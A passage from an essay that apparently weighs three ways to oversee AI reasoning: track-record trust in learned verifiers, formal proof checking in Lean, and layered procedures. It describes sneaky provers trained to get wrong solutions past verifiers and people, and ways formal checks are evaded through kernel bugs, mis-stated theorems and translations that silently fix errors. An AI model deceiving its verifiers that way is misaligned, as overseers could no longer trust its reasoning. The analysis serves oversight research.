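| Robustness analysis | See whether differently built models give the same result | See whether verifiers with different designs and training data agree |
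| History of successes and failures | Draw on techniques that have worked before | Record which verdicts later held up |
| Expert knowledge | Have specialists assess the assumptions and the plausible range of results | Have mathematicians choose the test proofs and assess the reported faults |

Part of the first row has no counterpart for learned verifiers. Programmers can compare a simulation's code with the equations it is supposed to solve, but nobody has written down the function a learned verifier is supposed to compute. This loss matters because Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge on the grounds that they rest on mathematics. Robustness is also harder to establish. Durán and Formanek cite two epidemic simulations for Italy, built on different principles, that agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. Agreement between two verifiers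 is weaker evidence if both learned from the same labels, since they may make the same mistakes.

A high score can also measure the wrong thing. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from about 1,850 ID photos. Its accuracy was about 95%. When they retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found some real pattern in the photos. Durán still denies that its output could justify believing someone is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network did not account for. He concludes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but also requires a fit with established knowledge and scrutiny by other researchers, such as debate and attempts at replication.

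The same problem affects a verifier whose record covers only final answers. Defenders of track records can accept this and insist on a record of verdicts about whether the reasoning is valid, scored by people who can tell. But then someone has to decide, on grounds other than the score, that those people's labels measure validity.

### Experts who cannot state their rule

People already rely on human judges whose criteria nobody has written down. A referee may sense that a step in a proof is wrong before finding out why, and an editor takes those doubts seriously because the referee's earlier doubts turned out to be right. OpenAI similarly chose the labelers for PRM800K by their record on screening questions.

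Tanswell and Berg, who are critical of AI proofs, grant in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that an expert's testimony can justify a mathematical belief very well, although they deny that it provides the special kind of justification that a proof does. They also discuss the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. Mathematicians widely accepted the proof even though no individual could survey all of it, and even those who worked on it believed that it contained many errors, all of them fixable. The ordinary justification that testimony gives is arguably enough for an overseer who wants to know whether a proof is valid.

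Anyone who rejects learned verifiers because their criterion is unknown therefore has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to human experts. Verifiers even have one advantage, because developers can test them on thousands of proofs with known errors, while journals rarely test their referees this way.

The comparison between learned verifiers and referees has limits. A referee can answer questions about an objection and withdraw it if the author has a good reply. Editors also have some idea of the mistakes referees make, because referees and authors have usually had similar training, whereas a learned verifier may make mistakes that no person would. And if a referee rejects a proof on a hunch, editors expect the referee to locate the gap eventually. The comparison works best when a proof is accepted, because a referee who finds no errors may report little more than having read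 the proof and believing it. The editor has to trust that report, much as an overseer has to trust a verifier that flags nothing.

### Reasoning with no formal system

The practical argument for track records is that most of the reasoning people want to check has no explicit rules to check it against. Balcan and colleagues observe that formal verification does not directly extend to many areas where people use language models, and name law and medicine as areas where mistakes have serious consequences. Suppose an AI system tells a tenant that a penalty clause in a lease is unenforceable because the penalty is out of proportion to the landlord's loss. No program can check that step against fixed rules. A lawyer could check it, but probably could not state a rule for "out of proportion" that every other lawyer would apply the same way.

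Refusing to use a tested method can also do harm. In *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, Bishop (2009) points to statistical models that predict violent reoffending more reliably than parole boards do. He argues that a theory of justification shouldn't imply that people ought to ignore such models.

This argument shows that requiring explicit rules would have serious drawbacks, but not that any particular verifier is reliable. A track record is also harder to establish where experts disagree. Balcan and colleagues' mathematical model assumes a target verifier that always agrees with an oracle, such as a human expert, about which steps are valid. If two good lawyers disagree about the lease, a verifier's 95% record may only mean it agrees 95% of the time with the lawyers who wrote the labels. Durán describes a similar problem with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended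 cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, though reports suggest many of the claims made for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgment.

### Norman and Truetemp

Two thought experiments test whether reliability is enough when the believer has no evidence of it. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects but has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. Keith Lehrer imagined Mr. Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly implanted a device that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Truetemp doesn't know why he has these beliefs, and he never checks them.

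Both men's beliefs come from reliable processes, so simple reliabilism counts them as justified. Many philosophers find this implausible. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, draws the usual conclusion that a belief can come from a reliable process and still not be justified. Someone who downloads an unknown verifier, sees no test results, and accepts every reasoning chain it accepts is in a similar position. If the verifier happens to be right 99% of the time, this person has been lucky, and few people would call this oversight.

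Goldman considers a related case, in which Jones has accurate childhood memories but hears from his normally trustworthy parents that they are false. Goldman judges that Jones is not justified in continuing to believe the memories. He therefore adds a condition that a belief is justified only if the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led them to give it up, such as weighing evidence they already have. On this view, a user who has read that a verifier misses errors in geometry can't justifiably trust it on geometry. The condition doesn't clearly help with Norman, who has no evidence either way.

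A better reply is that people who use a tested verifier have evidence of its reliability, unlike Norman, the clairvoyant who has no evidence that his power is reliable. Goldman notes that even wishful thinking could justify beliefs if people had learned by induction that it was reliable and relied on that finding.

In a more realistic example from Bishop, a doctor named Sandra has to decide whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a decision tree that she knows has outperformed doctors. The tree classifies a patient as high risk if their systolic blood pressure fell to 91 or below at any point in the first 24 hours, or if they are older than 62.5 and have sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm. It classifies everyone else as low risk. Bishop contrasts Sandra with Andres, whose brain happens to follow the same tree, though he doesn't know how it works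 or how reliable it is. They reach the same verdict about the same patient, but only Sandra can cite the tree's record.

Sandra's tree is an explicit rule, since anyone who applies it will get the same answer, but she trusts it because of its record. A tree with the same questions and arbitrary cutoffs would be just as explicit, and nobody should rely on it untested. So an explicit rule is not enough to justify trusting a prediction, and a good record seems to provide most of the justification.

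However, the reply changes where the user's justification comes from. In Goldman's basic theory, it comes from the verifier's reliability alone. In the reply, it comes from an inductive argument that the new verdict is probably right because most of the verifier's verdicts on tested proofs were right and the new proof is like the tested ones. The tests need a source of correct verdicts other than the verifier itself. Even with those verdicts, the argument depends on what makes a new proof "like" the tested ones.

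### Reliable on which proofs?

Goldman noticed in 1979 that how reliable a process is depends on how broadly one describes it. Conee and Feldman (1998) developed this into a major objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that a maple tree is there. The process that produced his belief can be described as forming a belief by sight, identifying a tree by its leaf shape, or identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). These types differ greatly in reliability. A reliabilist needs a principled way to choose the type that determines whether Smith's belief is justified, rather than picking whichever gives the answer that already seems right. Conee and Feldman examine types drawn from common sense and from psychology, and conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

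Developers can specify the verification process exactly by naming the network and the prompt, but they still have to choose the class of inputs on which to measure its reliability. To be useful, that class has to include more than the new proof. If it contained only that proof, a verifier that always gives the same output for the same input would be either 100% or 0% reliable on it, and nobody could tell which without already knowing whether the proof is valid.

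Suppose a verifier has these test results:

| Class | Proofs tested | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra proofs | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Proofs longer than 40 steps | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The two classes share 40 proofs. The verifier accepts a new 50-step algebra proof, which belongs to both classes. One person cites the 95% and trusts the verdict, while another cites the 60% and doesn't.

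They can't tell from either figure how well the verifier does on long algebra proofs, because the table is consistent with any number of errors on those proofs from 0 to 40. If the verifier judged all 40 correctly, its 50 errors in algebra were all on short proofs, and its 80 errors on long proofs were all in other subjects. If it misjudged all 40, it made another 10 errors on short algebra proofs and another 40 on long proofs in other subjects.

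Suppose 26 of those 40 verdicts were correct, or 65%. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 80%. The new proof also uses induction. If only five of the 40 tested proofs do, and the verifier judged four of them correctly, the interval for that class runs from 28% to 99%. Narrowing the class makes its proofs more like the new one but leaves fewer tests for estimating accuracy.

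The share of flawed proofs a verifier receives also affects how often the proofs it accepts are valid, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a verifier passes 5% of flawed proofs and fails 5% of valid ones. If half the proofs it receives are flawed, 95% of those it accepts are valid. If 90% are flawed, as they might be when a generator attempts problems that are too hard for it, only 68% of those it accepts are valid.

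Test results can also mislead because of which cases the testers include. Bishop imagines Paula, who spends an afternoon doing thousands of simple sums and then, from 4:55 to 5:00, forms absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends them by pointing out that nearly all the beliefs she formed between noon and five are true. A developer could make the same mistake with a test set of 9,500 school exercises and 500 olympiad proofs. A verifier that is right on 99% of the exercises and 40% of the proofs scores 96% overall, but that score is almost useless for predicting whether it will judge the next olympiad proof correctly.

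Bishop argues more broadly that every plausible theory of justification faces this problem, because each must allow people like Sandra to rely on a method they know to be reliable. In *The specificity of the generality problem*, Conee (2013) responds with a version of the problem that is specific to process reliabilism. Whoever is right, a user who cites test results has to choose a class of proofs.

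Recent work on computational reliabilism addresses this through good testing. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat reliability as always relative to a task and warn that good overall figures can hide failures in subgroups. They ask for evidence including external validation, separate results for relevant subgroups, stress tests for foreseeable changes in the inputs, and rules about when not to use the system. They also want developers to track versions and tell users about changes, since an updated model may behave differently from the version that produced the track record. In the example above, a developer who followed this advice would test the verifier on several hundred long algebra proofs, and until then would tell users not to rely on it for them.

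This advice is sensible and may be enough for many purposes, but testers have to guess which subgroups are relevant. Sandra's tree shows which facts about a patient affect its output, although its accuracy may also vary with other facts. Nobody can inspect a learned verifier and see whether its verdict depends on a proof's length, its notation or the style of the model that wrote it. Testers can vary each of these, but the verifier may still fail on a feature that nobody thought to test.

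## The case for requiring rules that can be checked

The verdict of a formal proof checker such as Lean depends only on published rules, so testers don't have to guess which features of a proof affect it. People who require checkable rules would therefore have an AI system put its reasoning in a form that such a program can check. They might still use a learned verifier to look for mistakes, but they would not treat its approval as grounds for accepting an argument.

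### How Lean checks a proof

A proof in Lean is code, and its author, human or machine, can use commands that search for a proof or fill in routine algebra. Lean expands the code into a *proof term*, which spells out every inference, and passes the term to the *kernel*, a small program that applies the rules of the logic. If a search command has a bug and produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects it. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so readers don't have to trust the author's skill or honesty.

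The proof that 1 = 2 fails this check at line 5. In Mathlib, Lean's main library, the cancellation rule is a theorem that requires a proof that the canceled factor is not zero, and the author has no such proof for a − b. Dividing both sides of line 4 by a − b doesn't help either, because Lean defines x/0 as 0, so the result is only 0 = 0.

Lean can also list every axiom a proof depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms. If an author writes "sorry" in place of a proof, or adds an axiom that assumes the hard part, the list will show it.

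An error in the kernel would be more serious, because no later stage would catch it. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a second checker for Lean proofs, lists three main safeguards: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification of the checker. A false proof can get past two independently written kernels only by exploiting an error in each.

Comparator is a tool for checking Lean proofs from untrusted sources. The user states the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where malicious code can do no harm, and then confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. The user can add a second kernel, nanoda, in which case only one of the two has to be correct, according to Lean's documentation. The Lean reference manual recommends Comparator for high-risk cases, including proofs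 from "unaligned AI".

Software around the kernel can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a bogus proof look checked. The list of axioms still revealed the problem, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within days.

### The four-color theorem

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what people know when they learn a theorem from a computer. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, each a graph (a set of points joined by lines), and a computer spent more than a month checking them. Nobody has since found a proof that people can check without a computer. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) describes the program as testing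 whether each graph can be colored with four colors, a simplification that doesn't affect the philosophical argument.

In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-color theorem rested on a kind of experiment. He said the case for it assumes that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. Because that assumption is about machines, only experience can support it. He concluded that people know the theorem empirically, as they know a reading from a laboratory instrument, whereas they know traditional theorems *a priori*, by reasoning alone.

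Tyler Burge rejected this conclusion in 1998, in an argument that starts from the role of memory. Partway through a long proof, a mathematician remembers proving a lemma (an intermediate result) the day before and uses it. Her proof relies on the reasoning behind the lemma, which her memory has preserved, and does not include the premise that her memory is reliable. She doesn't have to test her memory before using the lemma, though she would have to stop if she found signs that it had failed.

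Burge held that Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way. The program did what they would have done with enough time and patience, and they could in principle have said at any moment which graph it was checking and how. Duede and Davey call such a process *mathematically transparent*. On this view, Appel and Haken believed the theorem because of reasoning the program carried out for them, so their knowledge was a priori, even though evidence of a malfunction could have undermined it.

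### A network and 1,834 graphs

Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network doing the same job. A mathematician trains it on many graphs, some four-colorable and some not, each labeled with the correct answer. It makes no mistakes on a separate set of test graphs. The mathematician gives it Appel and Haken's 1,834 graphs, and about a minute later it classifies all of them as four-colorable.

Duede and Davey argue that the mathematician now has inductive, perhaps strong, grounds for believing the theorem, but no a priori knowledge of it. Nobody knows what procedure the network followed, so nobody can treat its output as their own reasoning done by machine. Burge makes a similar point about a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A good enough track record would give people inductive grounds for believing the genius, but Duede and Davey do not count this as mathematical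 knowledge.

The inductive grounds can also be weaker than they look. Suppose the network made no errors on 10,000 test graphs. At 95% confidence, this shows only that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the network would have about a 42% chance of misjudging at least one of the 1,834 graphs, and a single error would invalidate the proof. The calculation also assumes that these graphs resemble the test graphs, which is doubtful because Appel and Haken picked them for a special role in their argument.

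Duede and Davey propose having the opaque system write out a formal proof and running a transparent checker on it. The proof may be far too long for anyone to read, but at any moment someone could in principle say what the checker is doing, such as confirming that inference 15,435 correctly derives B from A and "A implies B". If the checker finds no errors, people know a priori that a correct proof exists and therefore that the theorem is true, regardless of how the system found the proof.

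A reliabilist, who thinks a good track record is enough to justify trust, might object that people also trust the checker because of its record, since its developers had to test it and hardware can fail. Duede and Davey reply that the tests only establish that the machine carries out a known procedure, and the belief in the theorem then rests on that procedure.

This difference matters for oversight even to someone who doesn't care whether knowledge is a priori. Tests of a formal checker support the claim that it applies certain rules. If it does, and the rules are sound, then every proof it accepts is correct, including proofs of kinds that nobody has tested. Tests of a learned verifier support only the claim that it is usually right about proofs like the tested ones. A reliabilist can accept all this and conclude that a formal checker is an unusually reliable process. The remaining dispute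 is whether a less reliable process is good enough for oversight.

### Formal proofs in 2026

In 2025, a good practical objection to requiring formal proofs was that few people could write them and AI models could not do it alone. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes the state of the art when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new. The agent could complete many complex proof steps, but it needed a human "project manager" to guide it. This objection no longer holds for mathematics.

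In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, though the job was expected to take years. The code is more than five times the size of Mathlib. People occasionally commented on priorities, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof uses only the three standard axioms and passed both Comparator and nanoda.

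Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a separate effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. He could compile the code himself instead of taking Anthropic's word for the result, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he did. He also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. That is a fair complaint from a mathematician who wants new ideas, but an overseer mainly wants to know whether the reasoning is valid.

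In October the company Axiom Math completed a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians had long accepted the classification even though no individual could survey the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Translating the original proof exposed many minor errors, such as typos and missing assumptions, and 34 more noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most substantial concerned a component called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found an issue in a published argument and used a different route (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

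Both sides can cite this case. The mathematicians who trusted the theorem were right, and so were those who believed its errors could be fixed. But only a formal proof settled the matter and showed which parts of the record needed correcting.

Smaller formalization projects no longer need a company's resources. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem is the result that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

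### Checking ordinary prose step by step

Most AI reasoning is in prose, so something has to translate it before a checker can apply rules. VeriCoT, a system from 2025, translates each step of a reasoning chain into first-order logic, a standard formal language, and uses an automated solver to test whether the step follows from stated premises. In the earlier example of the tenant with a penalty clause in the lease, a solver can confirm that the clause is unenforceable if disproportionate penalties are unenforceable and this penalty is disproportionate. It can't determine whether this penalty is disproportionate, but it isolates that premise for a person to judge.

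*Theoria* (2026) also makes the structure of prose reasoning explicit. It represents a solution as a series of states, checks each transition between them, and audits the initial state for premises that do not appear in the problem. However, language models judge the transitions, and *Theoria* acknowledges that these judges are not proof rules, so readers can see every step but not the standard used to accept it.

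Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, describe a system that has Lean check the steps of students' handwritten or typed proofs. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the proof into small assertions and resolves vague references.
2. A model turns each assertion into a Lean statement without proving it.
3. A model tries to prove each statement, using Lean's error messages to revise failed attempts.
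4. If every statement has a proof, a model tries to combine them into a proof of the original problem.
5. A model translates the Lean statements and any errors back into prose, without access to the student's text, so that the student can see what Lean actually checked.

The team tested LeanSide in an undergraduate linear algebra course. Students in 23 study sessions submitted 137 proofs, and experts judged 56 of them fully correct. LeanSide reported an error in 11 of those 56, a false rejection rate of 20%, and marked four more as incomplete. The false rejection rate for individual steps was only 4%, but one rejected step is enough to fail a proof.

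These rejections are weak evidence about Lean's rules, because a common cause was that the model in stage 3 failed to prove a valid statement. The designers had chosen fast models and supported them with a library of lemmas for the expected solutions, so unusual approaches often failed. Stronger provers should reduce the problem. False acceptances were very rare among steps that LeanSide had translated faithfully. Guo and colleagues found one, which occurred because a model had labeled a wrong assertion as a repetition of a known fact, and LeanSide doesn't check assertions with that label.

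The translation is a bigger concern. LeanSide misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so it was about ten times as likely to misrepresent an incorrect step. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, that kept Lean from parsing the statement as meaningful mathematics. The model then corrected the error so that the statement would compile, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning. Lean can't detect this because it receives only the corrected version. The translation back into prose helped, and students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps.

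### Proofs that change in translation

LeanSide's designers at least tried to preserve the original reasoning. Many systems that translate proofs into Lean succeed, by their own standard, whenever Lean accepts the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The faulty proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true, but anyone who took Lean's verdict as a check of the original argument would have accepted a false factorization.

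Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean proof that OpenAI released as proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues object to treating the Lean proof as a check of the paper, though they don't claim the paper is wrong and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct.

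The mismatch is harmless to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because the Lean proof is enough by itself. It matters to someone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper or find out whether the AI system's written reasoning was sound. For that person, the Lean proof is like a correct final answer, which flawed reasoning can also produce.

Defenders of explicit rules can respond by treating the Lean code as the reasoning under review and the prose as an unofficial summary. The code then no longer has to match the prose, but nobody will read the code, which may run to millions of lines.

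### When the statement is wrong

An error in the formal statement of a theorem is more serious, because Lean then certifies a claim that nobody meant to make. Such errors can be very small. The Kepler conjecture concerns how densely equal balls can fill space, and the maximum density is π/√18, or about 74%. Inside a ball of radius r, the density can be slightly higher because of effects at the edge. Compare two ways of bounding the excess:

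- For every packing there is a constant c such that the density is at most π/√18 + c/r.
- There is a constant c such that, for every packing, the density is at most π/√18 + c/r.

The second version is stronger because the same value of c has to work for all packings. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a 2017 observation that Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the conjecture, had proved the first version where the intended statement required the second. Lean or any similar checker would accept a valid proof of either version without indicating which was intended.

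Default values can also change a statement's meaning. In an example based on one from Bastounis and colleagues, a text defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Every natural number is the sum of itself and 0, so no such n exists and r is undefined. But Mathlib has a function that finds the smallest element of a set of natural numbers and returns 0 if the set is empty. If a translation uses this function, n is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts the claim.

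Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether definitions of this type succeed, even with a solution to the halting problem, the classic example of a problem that no computer can solve. The result is less damaging than it sounds because it concerns the hardest possible cases, which human translators could not handle either, and because a translator can still decline when in doubt. A cautious translator can also use a different Lean function, which returns the smallest number with a property only if it receives a proof that such a number exists.

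In practice, ordinary carelessness may be the larger problem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. For one of the books, Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined that book and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta's project included checks for faithfulness, but AI models performed most of them.

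Counting verified theorems can be misleading even if each theorem is stated correctly. *ProofVMM* (2026) examined a contribution to Prove2Me, the platform that Claude's agents used for Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel had accepted the contribution's 21 auxiliary theorems, but none of them helped prove the target theorem, which remained open.

### What people still have to read

Defenders of formal proof reply that only the statement needs human judgment. An older version of the Lean manual likewise says that Comparator's check is meaningful if the trusted statement is correct and the sandbox is safe. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check. It takes one line, and Comparator confirmed that it matches the version already in Mathlib.

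The 13 million lines behind that statement contain many definitions that Claude wrote, and some may not mean what their names suggest. Even an incorrect definition of "modular form", a central concept in the proof, could not make the final theorem false, because the theorem's statement mentions only whole numbers, powers and addition. As long as the kernel is correct, the theorem follows from the axioms, whatever intermediate definitions the proof uses.

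Kallel and El Louadi measured how much people still have to read in less convenient cases. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and computer science with Lean proofs. The proofs take up 20.6 MB, while the statements that need an expert audit take up 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. On size alone, the defenders are right. But the statements also introduce 218 new definitions, although Mathlib's would often have worked, and a reader has to compare each one with its standard meaning.

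One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain infinite groups can be recovered from operator algebras built from them. The Lean statement of this result is 223 lines long and includes 22 local definitions. Auditing it requires a specialist in operator algebras who also reads Lean fluently, and very few people qualify. OpenAI's records list the whole release as "agent-reviewed", which indicates that AI agents, rather than human experts, reviewed the statements.

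Within a day, a critique claimed that the groups in the counterexample violate one of the conjecture's conditions. Others disputed this, and the question was still unsettled four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with an OpenAI result from May, for which five mathematicians published a human-verified version on the day it was announced. They conclude that when proof checking takes almost no effort, the burden shifts to scarce experts. Their evidence is two cases from one company, but the conclusion is plausible because AI systems can produce formal statements much faster than specialists can read them.

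Kallel and El Louadi are less convincing when they argue that reading the statement could not settle the Connes dispute. They say the dispute is about whether the lemmas in the proof apply to the groups it constructs. But refuting the conjecture only requires that suitable groups exist. They also report that the statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, and if the checkers are correct, then groups satisfying the condition exist, and any mistake must be in one of the other definitions. An expert could look for it without reading the proof.

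### Checking the statement by machine

Software can do part of this work. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes mechanical tests for formal statements. One checks for contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion would follow, and another is numerical. On ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems with Lean translations, the numerical test flagged 85 statements, all of which the dataset's labels marked as incorrect. It also caught a false error bound that the translator had copied faithfully from the source, which a check for faithfulness alone would have missed.

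*KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, uses a fixed script to report which assumptions each Lean proof uses. This makes it harder to hide a condition that the original theorem did not have.

Software can also compare two formal statements, but proving each from the other does not show that they mean the same thing. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator that changes "there are infinitely many odd numbers" to "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both are theorems, so Lean can prove each from the other by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion directly. *SemantEq* (2026) audits the equivalence proof and rejects it if it does not rely on the assumed statement.

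But to use such a comparison to check that a formal statement S matches a question Q written in prose, a program needs a correct formal version of Q. Checking that this version matches Q is the same problem again, so at some point someone has to judge that a formal text means what people intended. Kallel and El Louadi trace this difficulty to James Fetzer's 1988 argument about verifying computer programs.

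*Fyan* (2026) narrows the task by splitting it between a language model and ordinary code. The model collects evidence that links parts of the source to parts of the Lean statement, and the code checks that this evidence is complete and consistent. The code can reject a judgment with gaps, but the model still interprets the source. If a human expert makes the final comparison, the formal route does what its defenders promise, but it takes the expert's time. If a model makes it, as in OpenAI's August release, people are again relying on a learned verifier, although the text it judges is hundreds of times shorter than the proof.

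## The case for trusting verifiers only within a larger checking procedure

Even with formal proofs, a learned verifier may still have to judge whether a theorem's statement means what people intended. People who take the middle position accept such verdicts, but only within a procedure that can catch the verifier's mistakes. DeepSeek's meta-verification and repeated analyses are a simple example of such a procedure, but closely related networks do all the checking and may miss the same mistakes. Other proposals add an adversary, an algorithm with proven properties, an opponent in a debate or an occasional expert check.

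A checking procedure can make a system far more accurate and still depend heavily on the verifier's accuracy. Balcan and colleagues analyze a generator that proposes one step at a time and tries again whenever a learned verifier rejects a step. Suppose only 20% of the proposed steps are valid, and the verifier passes all of these and 5% of the invalid ones. Then 83% of the accepted steps are valid, and 16% of ten-step chains are fully valid. Without the verifier, only about one chain in ten million would be fully valid. If the verifier passed only 0.1% of invalid steps, 96% of chains would be.

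### Training a verifier against an adversary

In an *interactive proof*, an idea from computer science, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapts this idea to train two neural networks. The verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover earns reward when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. So the prover benefits from giving good evidence when the correct answer is yes, and from deceiving the verifier when it is no.

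In one of their tasks, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a plus sign of a certain color. It can examine only part of the image, and the prover sends a message about where to look. When there was a plus, the prover learned to send its coordinates. When there was none, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier learned to reject it.

The result depends on which network commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues prove that if the prover does, its best choice is to send uninformative messages, since the verifier would use any information to answer "no" more accurately. If the verifier commits first, before either network receives the question, the game has the right equilibria (outcomes in which neither side gains by changing strategy), where some prover can always establish a true "yes" and no prover can establish a false one.

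To test the result, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also optimized the messages directly. The verifier accepted almost no false claims, while one that had trained with a cooperative prover accepted all of them. Both had looked reliable with the provers they trained with, so a good record with a cooperative prover is weak evidence of how a verifier will handle a deceptive one. The tasks were tiny, however, and the researchers concede that their search may have missed some false proofs.

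### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, brought the game to language models at OpenAI. They wanted solutions to be *legible*, meaning that people can easily check them, and used a small verifier as a stand-in for people. Each round of training on grade-school math problems works as follows:

1. The prover writes solutions, and a program marks each one right or wrong by its final answer.
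2. A verifier, typically with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. The prover trains by reinforcement learning in two roles. In the *helpful* role it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the *sneaky* role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the training data and train a fresh verifier on the mixture, so that the same trick is less likely to work again.

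Each solution's reward depends on how its score compares with the average for its batch. Suppose four sneaky solutions score 4, 2, 1 and 1, for an average of 2. The first gets 4 − 2 = 2 if its answer is wrong, as the role requires, and −2 if its answer is right. The other three each get −1 because they are no more convincing than average.

If the two roles write in different styles, a verifier can do well in this game by recognizing the sneaky style, without learning to find errors. In the first round, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly. By the last round, its accuracy was close to chance, which is some evidence that the later verifiers had to rely on more than style.

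Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. For comparison, they had also trained a prover on correct answers alone, and its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on such solutions as on less optimized ones. Under the game's training, people's accuracy on helpful solutions rose from round to round and ended about level with their accuracy on the original model's solutions. However, the game achieved only about half of the gain in correct answers that came from training on answers alone, a shortfall called the *legibility tax*.

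Participants in a pilot study of ten people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may explain the decline. If the decline is real, it matters for oversight. The helpful and sneaky provers are one model with different instructions, so the training that makes honest solutions easier to check would also teach the model to write wrong ones that people are more likely to accept.

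The verifier's criterion remains as opaque as before, and the labels still come from final answers alone, but the game provides better evidence about the verifier by testing it against a model trained to fool it. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack the team tried after the first round, while some attacks still beat smaller verifiers several rounds later. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a verifier against all possible sneaky provers. Anyone who relies on such a verifier is trusting that the attacks in training were at least as good as the ones it will face.

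### Separating the solution from the explanation

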